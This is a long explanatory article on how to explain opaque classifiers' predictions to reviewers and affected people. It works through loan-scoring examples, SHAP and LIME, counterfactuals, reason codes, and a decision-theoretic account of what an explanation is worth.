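# Explaining an Opaque Classifier's Predictions to the People Who Must Act on Them

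## The classifier, the people who act on it and the kinds of explanation

A classifier is a procedure that uses recorded facts about a case to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as loan applicants likely or unlikely to repay. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use classifiers to support decisions about people, and many of these produce a score or a label without reasons that anyone could check. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to supply the reasons afterwards. Officials and clinicians need those reasons to decide whether to accept or override a prediction, and people who want an unfavourable decision reversed need them to seek that reversal.

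### Scores and thresholds

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe classification as guessing an unknown outcome from things one can observe. The things observed, such as income or credit history, are the features of the case, and the guess is the label, or prediction. Classifiers commonly reduce the features to a single number, the score, and then compare it with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes from one class to the other. The body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is a familiar score. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using it as a classifier, though probably not a very accurate one. Nobody had to learn that formula from data, whereas in machine learning a program fits the score to past cases with known outcomes.

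The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a lender loses nine times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, the lender's average gain from approval is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. A lender that loses only as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one would set the threshold at 0.5. Given the same applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, the first lender would refuse her and the second would approve her.

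### A loan application

An invented lender scores each application with this formula and approves at 0 or above:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.03 × percentage of card limit used − 0.5 × missed payments

One applicant has an income of 40,000, uses 70% of her credit card limit and has missed one payment.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
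| Income in thousands | 40 | +0.04 | +1.6 |
| Percentage of card limit used | 70 | −0.03 | −2.1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | −1.0 |

Her score is −1.0, so the lender refuses the loan.

The rule's form is realistic, but three terms are unrealistically few. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) studies classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and decide in the person's favour if the total is 0 or above. The credit classifier in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used seventeen features and was trained on records of loan applications from 1970s Germany. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the case. No feature has a fixed weight in a random forest, because the effect of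 a longer loan, for example, may depend on the applicant's savings or job. The three-term formula is useful because a reader can check every explanation of the refusal by hand.

### Two sources of opacity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. The random forest is opaque because it is too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US bail and parole decisions when Rudin wrote, is opaque because it is proprietary. Its maker computes a person's risk of re-arrest from more than 130 factors and does not publish the method. Even the loan formula, which a clerk could work out on paper, would be opaque to the applicant if the lender kept it secret. The owner of a simple secret model can state the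 exact reasons for a decision if willing, but the owner of a complex model needs some further method to extract them.

Rudin advises replacing such models instead of explaining them. She reports that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful features, and that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, are more cautious. They build prediction systems with government agencies, using data as varied as jail bookings, ambulance dispatches and mental health files, and point out that reducing such data to a few clean features takes a great deal of work. They want the trade-off measured for each problem. That seems right, because Rudin's case is strong for re-arrest,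 where researchers have built and tested the simple model, but weaker as a general rule. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that creditors long relied on scorecards and other simple algorithms but have recently begun to use more complex models as well.

### Who receives an explanation, and what they can do with it

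The reviewer sees the prediction and makes or confirms the decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate the need for this role with a city that inspects homes for lead. If 5% of all homes and 30% of the homes flagged by a model have a lead hazard, flagged homes are six times as likely to have a hazard as homes picked at random, but the model is still wrong about seven in ten of them. An inspector who could tell the correct flags from the wrong ones would do better than the model alone. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when a reviewer follows correct predictions and overrides wrong ones, and over-reliance when the reviewer follows a wrong one.

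Reviewers may also have information that the classifier lacks. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) observe in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that a clinician can see the patient. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to factor it in by hand, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. An explanation that showed the omission would change what the judge does next.

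Many reviewers must also choose how to help. A model may flag a student as unlikely to finish school on time, but a student who is being bullied and one who has no way of getting to class need different help.

The affected person, about whom the decision is made, has two routes. The first is to change the facts of the case. Ustun and colleagues use the term recourse for a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within their control, such as debt but not age. The second is to contest the decision, for instance by showing that the data are wrong. A successful challenge to the data may not change the decision. Suppose the missed payment on the loan applicant's record is a bank's error. She disputes it, the bank corrects the record, and her score rises from −1.0 to −0.5, but the lender still refuses the loan.

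Whoever runs the system can correct or withdraw it. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a police department that predicts which officers are at risk of misconduct. A ruling that an incident was unjustified often comes long after the incident. If developers train the model on the complete incident file, it can rely on the ruling, which nobody will have when the prediction is made. An explanation that ranks the field "case state" as very important would reveal the mistake to a developer. It would be little use to the flagged officer, who needs to know what to dispute or do differently. Recipients also differ in what they can understand. A senior officer can make sense of a high number of past investigations as a reason, but not of "positive first principal component of arrest data".

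An explanation is actionable if it tells its recipient something they can use to choose or carry out one of these actions.

### The kinds of explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the common kinds of explanation by the question a user might ask about the model. Feature attribution answers "why?" by giving each feature a number for its share in one prediction. For the loan formula, the simplest attribution is the last column of the table above: +1.6, −2.1 and −0.5. For a complex model, the shares have to be estimated. SHAP, the most widely used method, averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features.

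Reason codes are a short list of the features that counted most against a case, without showing how much each one counted. US lenders have to give such reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant in the example would read "card use" and "missed payments".

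A counterfactual explanation answers the question "how to?" by giving changed feature values under which the classifier would have decided otherwise. If the applicant had used 36% of her card limit instead of 70%, her score would have been +0.02 and the lender would have approved the loan. She can act on this only if she can pay down the card. Methods for computing recourse search only among changes the person can make.

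Similar examples are other cases shown to answer the question "what else?" Guo and colleagues distinguish the nearest case with the same predicted label from the nearest case with a different one. Alongside the refused applicant's case, a lender might show someone with an income of 42,000, card use of 72% and one missed payment (score −0.98, refused), and someone with an income of 45,000, card use of 40% and one missed payment (score +0.1, approved). The reader has to work out which differences mattered.

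A written explanation is a paragraph in ordinary language. In the method that Van den Bulck and colleagues examine, a large language model receives the applicant's feature values and the three largest SHAP values and turns them into a letter. One letter tells a German applicant that the length of the loan counted most against the application, at 48 months compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. This is far easier to read than a column of decimals, but the translation can introduce errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five language models tested, got the direction of a feature's effect right 98.6% of the time, while the two small models got it right 71% and 76% of the time. Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, in which a feature that helped the applicant appears as a reason for refusal because it sounds like one.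 Having no checking account, for example, counted in favour of applicants in the German data.

### True, satisfying and useful explanations

Guo and colleagues distinguish three things researchers measure when they call an explanation good: its internal properties, such as faithfulness; users' judgments of it; and how much it improves performance on a concrete decision task.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier does. Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful, since it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. Her example is the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. She replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her argument is strong against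 explanations that substitute a second model for the classifier, but much weaker against a counterfactual about one applicant, which covers a single point and can be exactly true, as the one about card use is.

The first step is to settle what an explanation is supposed to be true of. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a bare list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it, and different measures of faithfulness test different readings. The loan applicant's letter is right to list "missed payments" in that the missed payment lowered her score by 0.5, but she would be wrong to conclude that a clean record would have got her the loan.

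People can find a false explanation more satisfying than a true one. A letter giving the missed payment as the main reason for the refusal would convince most people, but it would be wrong about the formula, in which card use weighs four times as much in her case. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

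People who are satisfied with an explanation don't necessarily make better decisions, either. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group got no explanation, and another got a "placebic" one that added nothing new, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The third group got an actionable explanation, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. On ten further cases without help, the average error was 2.52 years in the actionable group, 3.05 in the placebic group and 2.87 in the group without explanations. Yet the actionable and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the program. The actionable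 group earned clearly higher bonuses for accuracy than the group without explanations, but its errors were not clearly smaller. Because the program was always right, the experiment tested whether explanations help people learn a rule, and it offers little evidence on whether they help people catch a wrong prediction.

Haag pooled experiments on classification tasks from 27 articles. Some of these experiments compared people who saw a classifier's prediction with an explanation to people who saw only the prediction. Across the 7,706 participants in those comparisons, explanations improved performance only slightly.

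## Defining the decision an explanation has to improve

The small average gain that Haag found could mean that the explanations were poor, or that the decisions left little room for any explanation to improve them. To tell which, we need to know how much improvement was possible. In a revised paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo and colleagues show how to calculate this before running an experiment. Their method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and starts with writing the decision down.

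### Writing the decision down

The description lists the actions open to the decision-maker and the possible states of the world. The decision-maker doesn't yet know which state is the true one. Each action has a payoff in each state, and each state has a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the individual case. In the main example of Guo and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test, for a patient who may have a disease.

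| Action | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Skipping the biopsy has the same value whether or not the patient has the disease, because the physician then never finds out. Compared with skipping it, a biopsy is worth 0.5 more if the patient has the disease and 0.5 less if not. The physician should therefore order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above one half. Suppose 30% of such patients have the disease.

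Listing the actions takes care, because people who use predictions rarely have only two options. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems that recommended drug doses or course placements. The participants described 60 actions, for which they relied on 12 kinds of information. Some doctors would call the on-call doctor or the pharmacist. If the analyst has listed only "follow" and "override", an explanation that prompts a useful phone call looks worthless. Another doctor, asked what they would do with a list of the variables the model used, struggled to name an action and settled on "I think I would trust the application more." That trust affects the payoff only if it changes what the doctor orders.

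The description must also cover what the decision-maker knows, including information missing from the model's inputs. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child welfare workers who take calls about children at possible risk. The workers hear what the caller says, but the algorithm has no access to it. Similarly, physicians hear patients express preferences that are never entered in the medical record. The analyst should list such knowledge separately because an explanation of the model cannot contain it.

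### What information is worth

A physician who knows nothing about the individual patient has to treat everyone alike. Ordering a biopsy for everyone yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, and ordering none yields 0.5. Guo and colleagues call the higher value, 0.5, the rational baseline. A physician who knew exactly which patients were ill would order biopsies only for them and average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. An explanation can therefore improve on the baseline by at most 0.15.

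Real information is less than perfect. Suppose that a chest X-ray looks suspicious in 25% of patients, of whom 90% have the disease, and clear in the other 75%, of whom 10% have it. The best policy is to order a biopsy after every suspicious X-ray, which pays 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is the rational benchmark, the most that anyone with this information could expect. For any information V, the formula is

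R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here v is what the decision-maker sees in one case, a is an action, s is the true state and u is the payoff. For each thing the decision-maker might see, one finds the action with the highest expected payoff, and then averages those payoffs over all cases. Writing X for the features of a case and ∅ for no information, Guo and colleagues define the theoretic value of an explanation as

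theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

The explanation doesn't appear in this formula. Hullman writes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that the upper bound depends on the task, not on the explanation method. If the bound is low, researchers should look for another task before they pay for an experiment.

A physician who already reads X-rays well has less to gain. Suppose she orders biopsies for 60% of the patients with suspicious X-rays, overlooks the rest at random, and orders none for the others. She averages 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.56. An ideal reasoner who knew only her decisions, H, could do no better than follow them. The human-complementary value is what that reasoner would gain by seeing the features as well:

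human-complementary value = R(H, X) − R(H) = 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04

The behavioural value is the difference the explanation makes to real people, which researchers estimate with a randomised experiment. If B is the average payoff with the explanation and B₀ the average payoff without it,

behavioural value = B − B₀

If the explanation raised the physician's average from 0.56 to 0.58, it would achieve half of the possible 0.04 gain. The behavioural value is negative when an explanation makes decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people start below the baseline. For example, a physician who ordered a biopsy for everyone would average 0.3, and an explanation that got her to follow the X-rays would raise her average by 0.3.

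### Chest X-rays and house prices

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy payoffs to MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records and chest X-rays, with cardiac dysfunction as the disease. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was room for explanations to help. Because every X-ray is unique, a reasoner who learned directly from the data would match each image to its one recorded outcome and appear infallible. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar images and accepted only groupings that worked about as well on cases set aside for testing. The 0.12 therefore describes groups of images, and a physician looking at the original X-ray could in principle do better.

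They also calculated how much each kind of explanation would convey to someone who saw nothing else, R(Z) − R(∅), where Z is the explanation. They compared SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case and reports that model's weights), and two kinds of similar example, those with the same label and those with a different label. The examples carried more information about the disease than SHAP or LIME did, but all four fell far short of 0.12, so a physician would still have to draw much of the information from the patient's record. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how much each explanation helps people in practice, which is a sensible warning because a reviewer hardly ever sees an explanation without the case.

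A house-price example in an earlier version of the paper shows how much people's own judgment may already cover. Knowing a home's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points, compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices. A reasoner who already had people's own price estimates would gain only 9 points from the same features.

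### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. With Ŷ for the prediction,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without any further knowledge of the true state, the original signal is worth at least as much as the derived one in every decision. Anyone who has the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, so those two are worth at least as much as all three. The reverse also holds, because anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation, so the values are equal. By the same argument, even the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees every feature the model used.

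This ideal reasoner knows how often the disease occurs with every combination of features, and calculates without effort. In the worked example, it already knows that 90% of patients with suspicious X-rays are ill, so a heat map showing that the model relied on the same shadow wouldn't change its decision. Physicians are more limited, so such an explanation could help them, but if they have the whole file, it can do so only by making the information in it easier to use. If they see only part of the file, the prediction and the explanation can also pass on something from the rest. Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, concludes that anyone proposing a new kind of explanation should state both the task it improves and how they expect people to use it.

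A physician can fall short of the ideal in several ways. She may get only a rough impression from the X-ray, in which case importance scores might help her estimate the probability of disease faster. Or she may judge that probability correctly but choose badly under time pressure. Comparing the scores with her medical knowledge might then help her estimate whether the prediction is right, and so how far to follow it. Someone who doesn't know how the features relate to the disease can't make that comparison, and would need a direct statement, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

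### What a reviewer can use

An explanation has to bear on the choice. The physician in the example orders a biopsy at any probability above 50%, so an explanation that moves her estimate from 70% to 90% doesn't change her decision. If a well-founded explanation moves her estimate from 45% to 55%, she orders a biopsy she would have skipped, but the expected gain is only 0.05, compared with 0.4 if it moves her estimate to 90%. An explanation helps her most when it shows that the probability is well on the other side of the threshold from her estimate.

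The reviewer also needs a way to check the prediction. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the prediction. In their main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path, which a person can trace far faster than they could find it. Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. In another of their examples, a model wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, though the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights would find the label convincing.

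Guo and colleagues think this requirement is too strict, because an explanation that doesn't settle the answer can still help someone with relevant knowledge. Fok and Weld also mention such a case, in which a lung cancer classifier highlights a mark outside the lung. A radiologist would have good reason to distrust that prediction, but she would still have to find out whether the patient has cancer. The two sides disagree mainly about how often explanations reveal errors this clearly, which Fok and Weld think is rare. When the question is whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will be re-arrested, a reviewer can check the data and whether the model's use of them makes sense, but nothing in the file can confirm the answer.

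The last requirement is that the explanation add to what the reviewer would have used anyway. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about predictions: a more accurate model may be no more useful if it has improved only at what the human already knows. But a weak signal can be valuable when combined with what the human knows. Suppose a physician's examination doubles the odds of disease, which raises the probability from 30% to 46%, still too low for a biopsy. The model has an independent finding that would also double the odds and would also be too weak on its own. Together they raise the probability to 63%, and the physician orders the biopsy.

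Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, built an explanation on this principle. They had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales, so that the model could use them better than the participants could. Average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when people saw only the prediction and by 5.88 when they also saw ordinary SHAP values, which is no real difference. It fell by 6.94 points in a third group, whose SHAP values were highlighted for the features that gave the model information missing from people's own estimates. With a second model that lacked the two disguised features, the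 group with highlights improved by only 5.31 points. Because the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often real reviewers have one.

### Different users, different decisions

Amarasinghe and colleagues identify five uses for explanations in public policy, based on more than a hundred projects. They illustrate all five with the police misconduct system. The decisions involved in these uses have little in common except that they rely on the same classifier.

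| Who decides | Actions | What they don't know | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release the model or repair it | Whether it relies on data it won't have in use | The features it relies on most |
| Ranking officer | Adopt the system or reject it | Whether its reasoning is sound | Its general patterns, in terms that police use |
| Internal affairs, on whether to act | Intervene or leave the officer alone | Whether this prediction is right | Signs that the prediction is unreliable |
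| Internal affairs, on how to act | Counselling, training or new duties | What lies behind the risk | Features that point to a remedy |
| Flagged officer | Dispute the record or change something | Whether the record is wrong, and what would lower the score | The reasons, and changes within the officer's power |

The same explanation can be useful for one decision and inadequate for another. Suppose it attributes an officer's high risk score to recent dispatches, and the records show a series of stressful calls. This helps internal affairs decide how to act, since they could move the officer to quieter duties. It is weaker evidence on whether the prediction is right, because many officers may have had similar months without incident. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest also showing how the model treats similar cases and which interventions similar people have received. They caution that the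 features a model relies on are not necessarily causes. If the stressful dispatches merely accompany the real problem, new duties will lower the score without reducing the risk.

Limited capacity also changes the decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a mental health programme that could reach only 200 people at a time, and a team of housing inspectors could visit about 300 buildings a month. Such agencies take a fixed number of cases from the top of the ranking, whatever their scores. An inspector who removes one building from the list makes room for the next, so the benefit depends on how the two compare, and even an accurate explanation of a single score covers only one of them.

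### Unknown payoffs, private knowledge and missing outcomes

These calculations depend on payoffs that somebody has to choose. If the payoff for doing without a biopsy is 0.8 instead of 0.5, perfect information can add at most 0.06 instead of 0.15. At 0.9 or above, the X-ray in the worked example has no value, because even a suspicious one no longer justifies a biopsy. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. When the payoffs are uncertain, they propose calculating the theoretic value across all possible thresholds and taking the lowest result. In the worked example the lowest result is zero, so the hospital would first have to agree on a narrower range of thresholds.

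The payoffs may leave out things that matter to the person deciding. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation reveals that the department mistreats women, and some students might then enrol out of indignation. The explanation has made their decisions worse as measured by expected regret, though they might disagree. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision as written omits something the person cares about. Another reader pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for the outcome might refuse to use a more accurate system if she cannot review its reasoning.

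Private knowledge weakens the benchmark. R(X) is a ceiling only for people who have no information beyond the features, and a physician who has examined the patient may beat it. Guo and colleagues assume that whatever people know will eventually show in their decisions, so H can stand in for their knowledge. But a yes-or-no decision to order a biopsy reveals very little of what the physician noticed. Reviewers may also be unsure what information they can add. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues report in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) that decision-makers in many settings don't clearly understand which information the algorithm has. A child welfare worker who assumed that the algorithm had accounted for the call would probably give its score too much weight.

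In many settings the true state also goes unrecorded. A child welfare agency learns the result of an investigation only if a worker opened one. For the chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used blood tests with age-specific cut-offs to decide who had cardiac dysfunction, so 0.12 is strictly the value of an X-ray for predicting those test results. They accept that past data may be no guide for some decisions, such as whether to invest in a start-up trying to upend its market.

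Judging reviewers case by case can mislead, even with a complete record of outcomes. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical features and the same prediction, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. A reviewer who follows the prediction both times is right once and wrong once, and no explanation based on those features could have helped the reviewer tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reviewers by whether they followed the model in the kinds of case where it was more likely than they were to be right.

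## Producing reasons for a single prediction

Once an organisation knows which decision an explanation should improve, an analyst has to find the reasons for the classifier's prediction. Often the analyst can only submit cases and see the scores it returns. LIME and SHAP, which Guo and colleagues compared on chest X-rays, both work from such queries.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain the loan refusal, the analyst makes up a few thousand variations on the applicant's record (income 40,000, card use 70%, one missed payment) and runs each through the lender's system to get a score. For example, a variation with an income of 42,000 and card use of 65% scores −0.77, and one with a second missed payment scores −1.5. The analyst then fits a linear model to all these scores, and the model's weights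 are the explanation. In fitting it, the analyst counts the variations closest to the real record most heavily and keeps only a handful of features so that a person can read the result.

Because the lender's formula is linear, LIME would recover its weights: +0.04 per thousand of income, −0.03 per point of card use and −0.5 per missed payment. Other classifiers have curves and jumps. Suppose the lender also subtracted a full point for card use above 65%. If LIME varied card use only between 66% and 74%, every variation would lie above the jump, and the fitted weight would still be −0.03. A spread wide enough to include the jump would give a much steeper weight. The analyst has to choose the spread, and there is no rule for which one is right.

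Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The analyst can measure how well the simple model fits the sampled scores and report that with the explanation. A system that returns only "approved" or "refused" is harder to explain because every small variation on a clear refusal is also refused, so the simple model has no differences in output to fit.

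### SHAP: dividing up a difference

LIME's weights describe how a small change would affect the score. SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the input features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for this division from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

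Take as the reference an average applicant with an income of 50,000, card use of 30% and no missed payments, who scores 1.1. The refused applicant scores −1.0, so there is a fall of 2.1 to divide. In a linear formula, each feature's share is its weight times the distance from the reference:

income: 0.04 × (40 − 50) = −0.4

card use: −0.03 × (70 − 30) = −1.2

missed payments: −0.5 × (1 − 0) = −0.5

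Income now counts against her, although its term in the formula was +1.6. Reading the terms directly means comparing her with someone who has no income, no card debt and no missed payments.

The division is harder when features interact. Suppose the lender takes off another 0.6 from anyone who has missed a payment and also uses more than half of the card limit. The applicant then scores −1.6. If the analyst turns the average applicant's record into hers one feature at a time, the extra penalty arrives with whichever of the two features comes second. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each feature takes half of the penalty. Card use gets −1.5, missed payments −0.8 and income still −0.4. In general, the share φ of feature i is

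φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of other features that already have the applicant's values, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is the score at that point. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive rule meets all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses share when the model changes so that the feature matters more. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first and third. The exact calculation requires a score for every combination of features, or 131,072 scores for the seventeen-feature credit classifier of Van den Bulck and colleagues. Programs therefore use a sample of combinations or shortcuts for particular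 kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### A different reference gives different reasons

The average applicant is only one possible reference. The table also compares the refused applicant with two applicants the lender approved.

| Feature | Average applicant (50, 30%, 0 missed; score 1.1) | Narrow pass (45, 40%, 1 missed; score 0.1) | Higher earner (60, 60%, 0 missed; score 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
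| Income | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Card use | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

Missed payments disappear as a reason when the comparison is with someone who has also missed one. When the comparison is with the higher earner, the order reverses, with income first and card use last. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) interprets attributions as explaining why a case got its score rather than the score of a chosen reference. The numbers in all three columns are correct, but each column uses a different reference. The average is a common reference but not always a meaningful one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible case with the average score.

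The choice of comparison group matters in more realistic credit models too. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her revolving credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to the gap between her and them. They then compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average. Her use of revolving credit now contributed most, although neither her record nor the model had changed. The official interpretation of the US credit rule lists comparisons with narrowly passing applicants and with all applicants among the methods for selecting reasons, so a lender has some freedom to choose which reasons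 it gives.

Reason codes come directly from this ranking. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that lenders typically score the features with SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones in the letter. If the refused applicant is compared with the average applicant, the reasons would be card use, missed payments and income. In other cases, the list may contain only things the person cannot change.

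### Similar past cases

Similar past cases are a familiar kind of explanation because people in medicine and law already check their decisions against earlier cases, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes.

The result depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Suppose the lender's files contain one person with an income of 41,000, card use of 71% and three missed payments, and another with an income of 50,000, card use of 60% and one missed payment. If the analyst measures distance in thousands, percentage points and payments, the first person is far closer to the refused applicant. But two extra missed payments lower the score by one point. If the analyst multiplies each difference by its weight in the formula, the distances are 1.07 and 0.7, and the second person is closer.

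An opaque classifier provides no such weights. If the analyst has access to a random forest's trees, they can instead count how often two cases end up at the same final branch. This measures how similarly the model treats the two cases, and Sudjianto and Burakov base one of their estimators on it.

Some classifiers predict by finding the nearest past cases and taking the majority label. Showing a reviewer those cases explains the prediction, because the classifier used them to make it. With any other classifier, a similar case is only an illustration, and a reviewer who treats it as the reason for the prediction is guessing.

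### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a second study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

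The loan formula shows how two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Ranked by size, LIME's weights put missed payments first (0.5), followed by income (0.04) and card use (0.03). Each weight here is the effect of a one-unit change, such as one more missed payment or one more percentage point of card use. SHAP, with the average applicant as reference, puts card use first because it measures the effect of the applicant's full difference from that average, which is 40 points for card use.

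*GRANITE* (2026) attributes other, subtler disagreements to how a method divides up interactions and how it treats correlated features. The same method can also give conflicting explanations when an analyst changes its settings, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes for a model that detects floods in radar images. Replacing the classifier with a different type of model can change the attributions even if the predictions stay the same, a problem that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines.

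Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. This is good advice for analysts, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to make a decision from two conflicting lists of reasons. An organisation should choose the reference and the method beforehand, based on the question the reviewer has to answer, so that nobody can later pick whichever list looks better.

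Methods may still differ in quality. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reconstructed models' predictions more accurately from SHAP explanations than from LIME explanations, though much of LIME's deficit came from the scale of its numbers.

### Correlated features

Most classifiers can't score a record with a missing value, so to leave a feature out of the calculation, an analyst has to substitute another value for it. If the features are correlated, every way of choosing the substitute causes problems.

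Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a moving company whose system recommends every man and no woman. Of its applicants, 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. The average recommendation is 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1.0, which leaves 0.1 to explain. If the analyst fills in missing values from people who match the applicant on the known features, then once the analyst knows that he lifts well, the value filled in for his sex is always "male", because every good lifter in the data is a man. Lifting ability therefore gets half the credit, 0.05, although the system ignores it. Anyone checking the system for discrimination would see sex given only as much credit as lifting ability, which is a legitimate reason to recommend a mover.

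Alternatively, the analyst can fill the gap with values from all applicants, whether or not they match. Sex then correctly gets the full 0.1 and lifting gets nothing. But the analyst must now query the system about women who lift well, and there are none in the data. A classifier's outputs for people unlike any in its training data may be arbitrary. Some combinations may even be impossible, such as a card with a balance of 900, a limit of 1,000 and recorded use of 20%.

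Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that such choices make the uniqueness proof meaningless, because each version of the Shapley value is unique only after someone has made those choices. The second way of filling the gap seems the better default for explaining what a classifier does, because it cannot give credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use.

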